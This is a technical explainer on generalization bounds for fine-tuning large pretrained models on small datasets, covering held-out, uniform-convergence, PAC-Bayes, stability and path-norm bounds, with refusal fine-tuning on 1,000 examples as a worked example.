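# Generalization bounds for fine-tuning large pretrained models on small datasets

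## What a generalization bound says about a fine-tuned model

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published founding results in 1971, for classifiers far simpler than today's, and researchers have since proved many bounds for neural networks. Most of those assume a network that starts from random weights and learns everything from one dataset. Language model developers instead train a network on trillions of words and then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, sometimes under a thousand, so that it follows instructions or refuses dangerous requests. Whether a bound can guarantee that the fine-tuning carries over to new requests depends on how far the weights moved and on whether the model meets the theorem's conditions.

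Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model with four billion weights by continuing its training on 1,000 labelled examples. Each example is a user's request labelled "answer" or "refuse", and the model makes a mistake when it does the opposite of what the label says. The training error is the share of mistakes on those 1,000 requests. The true error is the probability of a mistake on a new request drawn from the same probability distribution. The generalization gap is the true error minus the training error, so a model with a training error of 1% and a true error of 6% has a gap of 5 percentage points.

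Nobody can observe a model's true error directly, but a generalization bound gives a computable upper limit on it. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the data, the true error is at most the training error plus an added term. Setting δ to 0.05 gives 95% confidence. A bound is vacuous if the error it permits is no better than trivial. A limit of 300% is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. With two labels, a limit above 50% is also vacuous because coin-flipping already achieves 50%.

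### The held-out bound

Suppose the developer has 500 more labelled requests from the same source that played no part in training. Write k for their number. Training is over before anyone looks at them, so the model's mistakes on them behave like k independent coin flips, each landing on "wrong" with a probability equal to the true error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, limits the chance that such an average falls below its expected value by t or more:

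P(true error − held-out error ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2kt²)

Set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ held-out error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2k )

For k = 500 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.055, so with 95% confidence the true error is at most 5.5 percentage points above the measured error. Nagarajan's (2021) dissertation on why large networks do well on new data, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, states the theorem with ln(2/δ), the constant for deviations in both directions, which would give 6.1 points.

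This calculation uses neither the number of weights, four billion, nor the training method. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of held-out examples, so a margin of 1 point takes about 15,000 examples. Hoeffding's inequality is also looser than necessary. The number of held-out mistakes follows a binomial distribution exactly, and Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, note that working backwards from that distribution gives a tight bound. The difference is large when mistakes are rare. For a model with no mistakes on 500 requests, the binomial bound on the true error is 0.6%, compared with 5.5% from Hoeffding. With 25 mistakes, the bounds are about 6.9% and 10.5%.

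Any bound computed from the training set should be compared with these figures. Such a bound may be useful even if it is looser, partly because it requires no held-out data. A developer with 1,000 labelled requests in total, instead of 1,500, would have to set aside half of them for a held-out test. In practice, this advantage has been hard to exploit. Foong and colleagues studied datasets of roughly 30 to 60 points, where withholding data substantially hurts the model, and tuned every part of a training-set bound to simple synthetic classification tasks. The resulting bound was competitive with a common, looser form of the held-out bound, but the binomial form still gave better guarantees.

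The other attraction is explanation. As Nagarajan observes, the held-out bound amounts to saying that the model does well on unseen data because it did well on other unseen data. It doesn't explain why training produced such a model. A tight bound that depended on, say, the distance between the trained and starting weights would at least point to a possible cause, which a developer could then try to control.

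### From one model to a class of models

The same formula does not guarantee a gap of at most 3.9 points when applied to the 1,000 training examples. Hoeffding's inequality requires a model chosen without regard to the examples that test it, and fine-tuning chooses the model because it does well on these examples. Any fixed model looks much better than it is on a small set of unlucky samples. The inequality limits the probability of drawing one of these samples but does not identify them. It therefore does not rule out training producing, for every sample, a model for which that sample is unlucky. This happens when a model memorizes the 1,000 answers and learns nothing else.

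The usual repair is a guarantee that covers all candidate models at once, known as uniform convergence. Let H be a finite class of models, fixed before the data arrive, and let |H| be their number. With n training examples, the chance that one given model's training error falls short of its true error by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). The chance that this happens to at least one model in the class is no larger than the sum of the individual chances, |H| · exp(−2nt²). Adding up probabilities in this way is called the union bound. Set the sum equal to δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ every model in H satisfies

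true error ≤ training error + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The added term depends on the number of candidate models only through its logarithm. For n = 1,000 and a million candidates, it is 9.2 points. For 20 candidates it is 5.5 points, the same as from a test on 500 held-out examples, so with more than 20 candidates the held-out test gives the smaller term. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, also proves a sharper version for a model with no training mistakes, provided some model in the class labels everything correctly. A model whose true error exceeds ε gets all n examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below exp(−εn). The union bound then limits the true error to (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n, or 1.7% for a million candidates.

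A model with four billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 64 billion possible settings, so ln|H| is about 44 billion. With 1,000 examples, the added term is roughly 4,700, or 470,000 percentage points. Reducing it to 50 points would take about 89 billion labelled examples. According to Nagarajan, the added term generally grows like √(p/n) for p weights and n examples, and the bound is vacuous once p reaches n. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) likewise attributes the vacuous bounds for language models largely to their number of parameters.

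The number of parameters is also a poor measure of what a model can fit. Zhao gives the example of a classifier that outputs the sign of sin(ax). Its only adjustable parameter is a, yet it can reproduce any pattern of labels on suitably placed points. Nagarajan recounts an experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained the same large network twice on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. With the correct labels, it did well on new photographs. With random labels, it still reached zero training error but did no better than guessing on new photographs. Both runs had the same number of weights, so a bound that depends only on that number cannot distinguish them. The bound has to depend on something about the trained weights. One option is to count the bits needed to write down the change that fine-tuning made (its description length) instead of the bits in the whole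 model.

### Rademacher complexity, PAC-Bayes and stability

Rademacher complexity measures how well the models in a class can fit pure noise. Attach a random sign ξᵢ to each training example zᵢ, plus or minus 1 with equal probability, and look for the model whose losses line up best with the signs:

R(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ ξᵢ · loss(h, zᵢ) ]

Here E is the average over all ways of drawing the signs. With high probability, every model in the class has a gap of at most 2R(H) plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. R(H) is zero if the class contains only one model, and one half if the class can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers on the 1,000 examples. In the second case, the bound allows a gap of 100 points. The random-label experiment suggests that an unrestricted deep network is close to this case. Theorists therefore restrict the class, for instance to networks whose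 weights are small or lie within a fixed distance of their starting values. This can work very well for linear classifiers. For one with weight vector w, the bound on the gap is roughly proportional to the length of w divided by √n and does not depend on the number of weights.

A PAC-Bayes bound charges a trained model for departing from a distribution over models, the prior P, fixed before anyone has seen the data. The trained object is a distribution as well, Q, for example the trained weights plus random noise. One common form follows from a result that Foong and colleagues credit to Langford and Seeger, with a refinement by Maurer. With probability at least 1 − δ,

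true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on models that have low probability under P. At n = 1,000, a divergence of 0 adds 6 percentage points to the bound, a divergence of 100 adds 23, and one near 2,000 makes the bound vacuous.

If the prior P and the posterior Q are Gaussians centred on the starting weights W₀ and the trained weights W, with the same standard deviation σ for every weight, the divergence is ‖W − W₀‖²/(2σ²), half the squared distance from initialization in units of σ. The pretrained weights are a natural centre for the prior in fine-tuning, and training often does not move far from them. However, the guarantee covers the model with noise added to its trained weights, so the model must still work with that noise. To keep the divergence below 100, fine-tuning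 can move the weights at most about 14σ from W₀. Noise of standard deviation σ on each of four billion weights has a total length of about 63,000σ, some 4,500 times that distance.

Algorithmic stability is a property of the training procedure. Let A(S) be the model that the procedure produces from the dataset S. The procedure is uniformly stable with constant γ if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example and any test example z,

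| loss(A(S), z) − loss(A(S′), z) | ≤ γ

The expected gap is then at most γ. Zhao presents a theorem of this type for stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a few examples at a time. If the loss is convex and smooth in the weights, and changes by at most G times the distance the weights move, then γ is at most 2G²/n times the sum of the step sizes. The trained model therefore cannot depend much on any single example when training is brief and the steps are small.

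That describes fine-tuning rather well, but the theorem does not apply because the loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 1,000 safety examples for five passes, or about 40 steps, in batches of 128 with a learning rate of 0.00001. If the theorem did apply, the formula would put γ below one percentage point for any G up to about 110.

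Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, replace the theorem with a computation that doesn't require convexity. Their software encloses all the weights that training could have reached if some examples had been different, then uses this enclosure to bound the change in loss. They applied the method to small networks and to classifiers trained on the outputs of language models such as Gemma-4-E2B, whose own weights stayed fixed. The enclosure becomes looser with deeper networks and longer training. The main guarantee is also about the average gap over possible datasets, which is weaker than a guarantee about the particular model a developer has trained.

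### Measuring weights with norms

A network stores each layer's weights in a matrix, and bounds use a norm to measure the matrix's size. Three norms are common. An example of such a matrix has rows (6, 8) and (4, −3).

The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector. This matrix sends (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1, to (10, 0), and it sends (0.8, −0.6), also of length 1, to (0, 5). No vector of length 1 ends up longer than 10, so the spectral norm is 10. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is √125, or about 11.2. The largest absolute row sum is the most that any one output can change when each input changes by at most 1. It is 14 here, from 6 + 8, and the other row gives 7.

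Each norm gives a distance from initialization when applied to W − W₀. If fine-tuning changes only the 8, to 8.1, the difference has a single non-zero entry and all three of its norms equal 0.1, while every norm of the trained matrix stays above 10. Bounds that depend only on the size of W don't account for how little fine-tuning changed it.

Depth is a separate difficulty because each layer can multiply a small change at the input by up to its spectral norm. Many bounds therefore contain the product of these norms over all L layers. For thirty layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, this product is about a billion.

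### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the size of the data

Pretraining is the initial phase in which a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the process for a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion weights. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material ("midtraining") and another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text they can handle. Post-training follows, and includes supervised fine-tuning on model answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 45 billion tokens of post-training for the Olmo 3 family, and 37.5 billion for SmolLM3, another open model, which was pretrained on 8 trillion.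 In both cases, post-training used less than 1% as many tokens as pretraining.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the pretrained weights and learns only an addition to them. For a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, the addition is the product of a d-by-r matrix and an r-by-k matrix, where the rank r is small. This reduces the number of trained weights from dk to r(d + k). With d = k = 2,560 and r = 8, the number falls from 6.6 million to 40,960. The finite-class bound becomes much tighter but is still too loose to be useful. At 16 bits per weight and n = 1,000, it adds about 1,500 percentage points for this one matrix.

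Preference data consist of prompts, each with two responses and a label for the better one. Developers use them to train a reward model, which scores responses, or to train the language model directly with direct preference optimization (DPO). Public collections can hold hundreds of thousands of pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) counts 272,898 in TuluDPO, and *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) lists 259,922 in the set for Olmo 3's instruction-following models and 61,135 in the widely used UltraFeedback. Developers typically train reward models on somewhat fewer pairs. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used 82,000, and *EnGRICH* (2026) used 60,000, of which only 12,000 came with critiques derived from human feedback. Individual training stages can use far fewer. *RightDiff* (2026) used 50,000 comparisons for supervised fine-tuning and then 5,000 for reinforcement learning,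 and the three public sets in *Preference Packing* (2026) hold about 12,700, 7,560 and 5,700 pairs. All of these datasets are far smaller than the 89 billion examples needed according to parameter counting.

Safety datasets, which pair harmful requests with the responses a developer wants, are smaller still. *EASE* (2025) trained small models in two phases, one with 10,000 harmful queries and the other with 10,000 adversarial and 1,000 direct ones. Wang and colleagues began with 529,816 harmful instructions, removed near-duplicates to reach 40,961, kept the 2,368 whose responses received full marks from an automated judge, and chose 1,000 of those to balance topics and sources. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 raised safety scores by an average of 40% across five models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), training on a full set of 40,000 examples cut the success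 rate of attacks from 19–38% to 1–2.5%, and training on 700 selected examples did about as well. A thousand examples is therefore a realistic size for safety training, though near the low end, and a very small one for preference training.

### Width, loss and starting weights

Three assumptions recur in the theorems, and fine-tuning puts each of them under strain.

Many bounds based on distance from initialization hold only when the width m, the number of units in a hidden layer, exceeds some function of n, the number of training examples. In a wide enough network, each weight barely needs to move, and the network behaves like a linear model around its starting point. This is called the lazy regime. A pretrained model's width is already fixed, commonly at a few thousand units. If a theorem required m to be at least n², 1,000 examples would require a million units. Some papers assume the lazy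 regime instead. *ARMOR* (2026), which fine-tunes a language model to answer telecommunications questions, derives its bound for a one-layer Transformer (the standard architecture of language models) and assumes that the weights stay close to initialization throughout training. Working language models have dozens of layers, and one would have to measure whether their weights stay close enough for such a bound to apply.

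Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker note that existing stability bounds commonly assume a loss that is bounded or Lipschitz, so the loss is the next thing to check. A Lipschitz loss changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in whatever it depends on. The plain error, 0 for right and 1 for wrong, is bounded but not Lipschitz, because it jumps between the two values. Developers usually minimize cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. Cross-entropy has no upper limit. A probability of one in a million, for example, gives a loss of 13.8.

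A standard workaround is to bound the ramp loss instead of cross-entropy. The ramp loss depends on the margin, which is the correct answer's score minus the highest score among the other answers. It falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from zero to a chosen threshold. Because the ramp loss is bounded, Lipschitz and never smaller than the 0-1 error, an upper bound on it also bounds the error rate. However, it counts correct answers with margins below the threshold as partial errors, and the bound gives no guarantee for cross-entropy itself.

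Theorems about training from scratch assume random and often small starting weights, but pretrained weights are neither. PAC-Bayes bounds are less restrictive because the prior can be centred anywhere, as long as its position does not depend on the n training examples. For a prior centred on a pretrained model, whether this condition holds depends on the data the model was trained on. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into midtraining to prepare the model for later stages. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 117,025 prompts in the preference stage of the earlier OLMo 2 that developers had reused from supervised fine-tuning. A model that enters the preference stage after supervised fine-tuning has already been trained on those prompts, even if the preference labels are new.

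Researchers can arrange independence by removing overlaps between the fine-tuning data and the data the base model has already seen. Ettinger and colleagues did this for both pretraining and midtraining data in one set of reinforcement learning experiments. The held-out bound also requires independence, so the 5.5-point bound no longer holds if the 500 test requests were in the pretraining text.

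## Two-layer networks: distance from random starting weights

For a linear model, a generalization bound can depend on the distance of the weights from their starting values instead of on their size, and the proof takes a few lines. Much of the later work on two-layer networks is an attempt to extend this result to nonlinear models.

### The linear case

A linear model computes a score by taking the dot product of an input vector x with a weight vector. Training starts at w₀ and ends at w₀ + u, so u is the change that training made. Let the class H contain every model whose change has length at most r. Leaving the loss aside for a moment, its Rademacher complexity, with random signs ξᵢ, is

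R(H) = E[ max over u of (1/n) Σ ξᵢ (w₀ + u)·xᵢ ]

The part containing w₀ is the same for every model in the class, so it comes out of the maximum. Its average is zero, because each sign is plus as often as minus. That leaves

R(H) = (1/n) E[ max over u of u·(Σ ξᵢxᵢ) ] = (r/n) E‖Σ ξᵢxᵢ‖

since a dot product is largest when u points the same way as the other vector and has its full length r. The squared length of Σ ξᵢxᵢ is the sum of the ‖xᵢ‖² plus cross terms ξᵢξⱼ xᵢ·xⱼ, and the cross terms average to zero. An average length is never more than the square root of the average squared length. If no input is longer than B, then

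R(H) ≤ (r/n) √(Σ‖xᵢ‖²) ≤ rB/√n

The starting weights no longer appear in the bound. By the contraction lemma, applying a loss that changes no faster than the score cannot increase the complexity. The ramp loss with a threshold of 1 meets this condition, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the generalization gap is at most 2rB/√n + √(ln(1/δ)/2n).

Suppose there are 1,000 examples with inputs of length 1, the starting weights have length 100, and training changes them by a vector of length 1. The bound on the gap is then 6.3 points plus 3.9 points for 95% confidence, or about 10 points. A bound based on the size of the weights uses a ball around zero that contains the trained model. That ball has a radius of at least 99, so the first term of the bound exceeds 600 points.

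w₀ can be a pretrained model as long as it does not depend on the 1,000 examples, and the same is true of the centre of a PAC-Bayes prior. The developer also has to fix r before seeing the data, or accept a slightly larger confidence term so that the bound covers several values of r at once.

### Why a hidden layer complicates the proof

A two-layer network has m hidden units. Unit j takes the dot product of its own weights wⱼ with the input and passes the result through an activation function φ. The usual choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The network then adds up the units' outputs, each multiplied by an output weight vⱼ:

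score(x) = Σ vⱼ φ(wⱼ·x)

The vectors wⱼ form the rows of the hidden-layer matrix W, and the numbers vⱼ form the output layer V.

Because ReLU is nonlinear, a unit's output generally can't be split into one part from its starting weights and another from the change in those weights. Suppose the starting weights give −1 on some input and the change adds 0.5. The total is −0.5, so the unit outputs 0. Applying ReLU to the two parts separately and adding the results would give 0.5.

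Training also changes the output layer V, which multiplies the starting features φ(W₀x). Even if the hidden layer never moves, the contribution of the starting weights therefore differs from model to model and no longer drops out of the bound. Every bound below that allows V to vary freely contains some term for W₀.

### The first bounds

‖·‖ is the length of a vector or the Frobenius norm of a matrix, and ‖·‖ₛ is the spectral norm. The formulas assume a single output score and inputs of length 1, and leave out constants and logarithms.

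Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound for networks of any depth in which a fixed reference matrix can be subtracted from each layer's weights. With the starting weights as the reference, the bound for two layers is

( ‖W‖ₛ ‖V − V₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖₁,₂ ‖V‖ ) / √n

The 1,2 norm adds up the absolute changes across all m units for each input coordinate, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared totals. It equals the Frobenius distance if only one unit moves, but can be √m times larger if all the units move by similar amounts, which is a factor of 64 for a layer of 4,096 units.

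Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, started from an empirical problem. They trained networks of different widths on three image collections (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN) and computed the complexity measures then in use. These measures increased with the number of hidden units, so they could not explain why wider networks did well on new images. Their own measure treats each hidden unit separately, multiplying the distance the unit moved by the size of its outgoing weights. In their experiments this measure fell as the networks grew wider. The generalization bound that follows from it is, roughly,

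( ‖W₀‖ₛ ‖V‖ + ‖W − W₀‖ ‖V‖ + √m ) / √n

The middle term resembles the linear case. The last term grows with width regardless of training. With m = 4,096 units and n = 1,000 examples, √m/√n is about 2, or 200 percentage points. The first term also grows with width when the starting weights are random. If the entries of W₀ are independent with variance 1, ‖W₀‖ₛ is about √m + √d, where d is the number of input coordinates.

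Two later results removed the separate √m. Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-dependent sample complexity of linear predictors and neural networks*, proved a bound in which the distance is multiplied by 1 + ‖W₀‖ₛ. Their proof requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. Daniely and Granot (2024), in *On the sample complexity of two-layer networks*, replaced the product with a sum, (‖W₀‖ₛ ‖V‖ + ‖W − W₀‖ ‖V‖)/√n, without requiring smoothness. Their proof is based on how many bits suffice to describe the network approximately. With random starting weights, both bounds still grow like √m because of ‖W₀‖ₛ.

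### How far training moves the weights

A bound based on distance helps only if the distance is small. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, measured this distance in networks with four hidden layers, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one experiment, they trained on MNIST until the network classified at least 99% of the images with a margin of 10 or more. They repeated this with different widths and numbers of examples, and with some or all of the labels randomized.

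As the width m grew, the distance from initialization stayed about constant or even fell, though at very large widths it sometimes rose slightly, at a logarithmic rate. In contrast, the Frobenius norm of each square hidden-layer matrix grows like √m even before training, under the standard random initialization that Nagarajan and Kolter used.

They also gave a theoretical reason to prefer distance from initialization. Hoeffding's inequality applies to an untrained network, so its generalization gap is of order 1/√n at any width. But the product of its squared Frobenius norms grows with the width m at least as fast as m to the power L − 2. In a five-layer network, doubling the width multiplies this product by about eight. A complexity measure based on the size of the weights therefore grows with width, while the untrained network's distance from initialization is zero.

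The distance from the starting weights grew with the share of random labels, and more steeply when there were more examples, as one would expect if memorizing takes more movement than learning a pattern. With correct labels, the distance grew with the number of examples n, typically at a rate between n^0.25 and n^0.4, which weakens the benefit of extra data. In the linear bound, 16 times as many examples would divide the main term by 4 if the distance r stayed fixed. If r grows at the measured rates, the term falls by between about a quarter and a half.

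Nagarajan and Kolter proved a bound that is independent of width, but only for networks with linear hidden units. The bound grows exponentially with depth L, like (r + 1)^L. They left open whether a similar result holds for ReLU networks. Nagarajan later gave examples in which every bound based on uniform convergence is vacuous, so a distance bound may not always be enough.

### A bound based on the path-norm

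A bound from April 2026 goes furthest towards an answer for networks with one hidden layer. It replaces the product ‖W − W₀‖ ‖V‖ with a quantity called the path-norm of the distance from initialization:

κ = Σ |vⱼ| ‖wⱼ − wⱼ₀‖

where wⱼ₀ is the starting value of wⱼ. Each unit's movement counts in proportion to its output weight, so movement in a unit that the output layer almost ignores costs almost nothing. For ReLU and inputs of length 1, κ is also the most that the hidden layer's movement can change any score.

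The path-norm never exceeds the product of the two Frobenius norms, and it is smallest relative to that product when the movement is concentrated in a few units with small output weights. For example, if there are 10,000 units, each with an output weight of 0.01, then ‖V‖ is 1. If one unit's input weights move by a distance of 1 and the others don't move, the product is 1 and the path-norm is 0.01. If every unit's input weights move by 0.01, both are 1.

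Write ρ for the root-mean-square length of the starting feature vectors φ(W₀xᵢ) over the training inputs. For a bounded loss that changes no faster than the score, the bound on the gap has the form

gap ≤ ‖V‖ρ/√n + κ/√n + √(ln(1/δ)/n)

up to constants and logarithms. It applies to any Lipschitz activation function, including ReLU, and holds for all W and V at once.

The proof begins by adding and subtracting the starting features:

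score(x) = Σ vⱼ φ(wⱼ₀·x) + Σ vⱼ [ φ(wⱼ·x) − φ(wⱼ₀·x) ]

The first sum is a linear model with weights V and fixed inputs φ(W₀x), so the calculation for linear models applies and gives ‖V‖ρ/√n.

The second sum contains the effect of moving the hidden layer. Earlier path-norm proofs used the fact that multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the length of wⱼ can be factored out of the activation function. The length of wⱼ − wⱼ₀ can't be factored out this way, because the starting weights are still inside the activation function. The new proof instead chooses a small distance a and separates the units that moved at most a from those that moved further.

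A crude estimate is enough for the units that moved at most a. Each one can change its output by at most a on an input of length 1, and adding up the effects of m such units gives at most √(5m) · a‖V‖/√n. The factor √m is not a problem because we can still choose a small enough to offset it.

For the units that moved further than a small cutoff a, the proof divides each unit's change in output by the distance it moved. The distances, multiplied by the output weights, add up to at most κ, so these units contribute at most κ times the largest correlation with random signs that any single unit's divided change can achieve. To bound this correlation, the proof sorts the possible distances into ranges that double in size, from a to 2a, from 2a to 4a, and so on. Within each range the distance varies by at most a factor of two, so dividing by it loosens the bound by at most that factor, and the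 linear argument bounds the complexity by 2/√n. Taking the maximum over m units and K ranges adds a term proportional to √ln(2mK). Without the cutoff, there would be infinitely many ranges.

Finally, the proof sets a = κ/(√m ‖V‖), where κ and ‖V‖ take the largest values the class allows. The contribution of the small movements becomes √5 κ/√n, which no longer contains the factor √m, so width enters the movement term only through the logarithm. Between 64 and 262,144 units, √m grows by a factor of 64, while √ln(2m) grows by a factor of about 1.6.

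With random starting weights, ρ grows like √m, because each additional unit adds another feature of about the same size. The new starting-weight term is therefore not logarithmic in the width, but it is smaller than the older term ‖W₀‖ₛ ‖V‖, and much smaller for narrow networks.

| Bound | Main terms, divided by √n | Growth with width for random starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues | ‖W‖ₛ ‖V − V₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖₁,₂ ‖V‖ | up to √m in both terms |
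| Neyshabur and colleagues | ‖W₀‖ₛ ‖V‖ + ‖W − W₀‖ ‖V‖ + √m | √m, even if nothing moves |
| Magen and Shamir | ‖W₀‖ₛ ‖V‖ + ‖W − W₀‖ ‖V‖ (1 + ‖W₀‖ₛ) | √m, also multiplying the distance |
| Daniely and Granot | ‖W₀‖ₛ ‖V‖ + ‖W − W₀‖ ‖V‖ | √m in the starting-weight term |
| Path-norm bound (April 2026) | ρ‖V‖ + κ | √m in the starting-weight term, logarithmic in the movement term |

The last column treats ‖V‖ and the distance ‖W − W₀‖ as constant.

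### How much the path-norm bound could still improve

Two lower bounds limit how much this result can be tightened. Both bound the Rademacher complexity of the whole class of networks with ‖W − W₀‖ ≤ r and ‖V‖ ≤ s, not the generalization gap of one trained network.

For the movement term, let r₀ be the length of the shortest starting vector among the hidden units. If r is at least r₀, the complexity for ReLU networks is at least (r − r₀)s/(2√2 · √n). To prove this, we move the unit with the shortest starting vector to zero, which uses a distance r₀. We can then use the remaining r − r₀ to turn it into any vector of that length, and give it all of the output weight. The class therefore contains every one-unit network of that size, and a ReLU unit is at least half as complex as a linear model. Since the largest path-norm in the class is rs, the upper and lower bounds agree up to a logarithmic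 factor when r is well above r₀.

The condition is mild for a network trained from scratch, because r₀ is the length of one unit's weight vector, while r measures the movement of the whole hidden layer. Fine-tuning could easily violate it. If the whole layer moves less than the length of its shortest weight vector, the lower bound is zero or does not apply, and a much tighter upper bound might exist for such small movements.

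The starting-weight term cannot shrink by more than a constant factor as long as V can take any value of length up to s. Fixing W at W₀ and letting only V vary gives a smaller class whose complexity is still at least ρs/(√2 · √n).

### The experiment on digits and photographs

The researchers who proved the path-norm bound computed it for two-layer ReLU networks on two binary classification tasks. The networks had to distinguish the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST (6,742 images of 1 and 6,265 of 7, or 13,007 in all) and airplanes and automobiles in CIFAR-10 (5,000 images of each). The researchers scaled every image to length 1. Network width ranged from 64 to 262,144 units on MNIST and from 64 to 131,072 on CIFAR-10, and they trained each network five times from different random starting weights.

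The researchers minimized cross-entropy and stopped training once the training error fell below 0.1 or after 20 passes through the data (50 for CIFAR-10). Stopping early limits how far the weights can move. They then evaluated the bound for the ramp loss with a threshold of 1, which meets the theorem's conditions.

The path-norm measured from W₀ was much smaller than the ordinary path-norm measured from zero, and it changed less with width than the other complexity measures. Of the bounds compared, only the new one stayed below 1 in every setting with all constants included. The widest MNIST network had about 268 million hidden-layer weights, or about 20,000 per training image.

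The comparison covered the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and several older ones, but the full calculation with constants left out the two closest competitors, by Magen and Shamir and by Daniely and Granot. The constants in Daniely and Granot's bound are hard to work out. The comparison's caption also gives the second dataset as ijcnn1 instead of CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 result is less certain than the MNIST one.

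With two labels, a bound above 0.5 is vacuous, so staying below 1 is a weak standard. The explicit formula gives a rough estimate for the widest MNIST network. The initialization gives each hidden weight a variance of 2/1,024, because the images have 1,024 pixels. Each ReLU unit then contributes about 1/1,024 to the mean squared length of the features. With 262,144 units, ρ is about √256, or 16. The output weights start with a total length of about √2. If they stay near that length, the starting-weight term is 2 × √2 × 16/√13,007, or about 0.40. The movement term adds at least 0.07 and the confidence term at least 0.04, so the bound on the gap is above 0.5 even before the logarithmic part is added.

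The starting-weight term is close to zero for narrow networks, about 0.006 at 64 units. A held-out test gives a tighter bound at any width. MNIST has 2,163 separate test images of these two digits, enough for a margin of 2.6 percentage points by Hoeffding's inequality.

### Starting from a pretrained layer

As in the linear case, the starting weights W₀ can come from pretraining. Random weights make ρ grow with √m, but pretrained weights may not. A developer can compute ρ for a pretrained layer by running the 1,000 requests through it.

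However, ‖V‖ρ cannot be very small in a network that works. If the hidden layer is still at its starting weights, the score on an input is at most ‖V‖ times the length of its feature vector, so ‖V‖ρ must be at least 1 for the training examples to reach a margin of 1 on average. With n = 1,000, the starting-weight term is then at least 2/√1,000, or 6.3 points, and it is that small only if V points in almost exactly the same direction as the features, up to the sign of the label. If the cosine of the angle between them is typically 0.1, then ‖V‖ρ is about 10 and the term is 63 points. Pretraining may help by producing features that line up better with the new task.

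A larger problem is that the bound measures the output layer V from zero. For networks trained from random weights, this loosens the bound only a little, because V's distance from its starting value is usually close to its final norm. In fine-tuning, V may start at a pretrained V₀ and hardly change. The starting-weight term stays at 2‖V‖ρ/√n even without any fine-tuning, when Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 3.9 points for the unchanged model.

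A small change to the proof repairs this. Write V = V₀ + U and split the score into three parts:

score(x) = V₀·φ(W₀x) + U·φ(W₀x) + Σ vⱼ [ φ(wⱼ·x) − φ(wⱼ₀·x) ]

The first part is the pretrained network, which is the same for every model in the class, so its average correlation with random signs is zero, just as for w₀ in the linear case. The second part gives 2‖V − V₀‖ρ/√n, and the third gives the same movement term as before. Both terms are now zero when the weights don't move. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues already has this property, though its ‖W − W₀‖₁,₂ can be much larger than the path-norm.

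The repair does not apply when fine-tuning replaces the output layer. For example, developers often build a reward model by replacing a language model's output layer with one that produces a single score. The new layer has no pretrained V₀ to subtract, so zero is a natural reference point.

### The bound with 1,000 examples

Reducing the dataset from 13,007 examples to 1,000 multiplies every factor of 1/√n by 3.6. Training on fewer examples may offset some of this increase by moving the weights less. At Nagarajan and Kolter's rates, the distance would shrink by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8, so the product of distance and 1/√n would still grow by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9. However, those rates come from deeper networks with random starting weights and may not apply to fine-tuning.

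The constants, which the simplified formulas leave out, become important at this size. In its explicit form, the movement term for a single output is at least

2(2 + √5)κ/√n

With n = 1,000, this is 27 points for κ = 1. The logarithmic part adds an amount that depends on how similar the inputs are. In a layer of 4,096 units, it brings the total to roughly 90 points if all the inputs point in nearly the same direction. The confidence term adds at least 16 points. The proof also rounds κ up to a whole number so that the bound can hold for all values at once, so the published version never falls below about 43 points with 1,000 examples. Someone applying it to fine-tuning could round κ in finer steps, though this would make the logarithm slightly larger.

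Finer steps would not help much if fine-tuning has to change the model's decisions. Suppose the pretrained model gives a harmful request a score on the wrong side of zero, and fine-tuning has to bring that score to a margin of 1 by moving only the hidden layer. Since κ limits the change in any score, κ must be at least 1, and the movement term is at least 27 points. A smaller margin would not lower this minimum, because a ramp loss with a threshold of 0.1 needs only a tenth of the movement but changes ten times as fast with the score. Reducing the minimum to 5 points would take about 29,000 examples.

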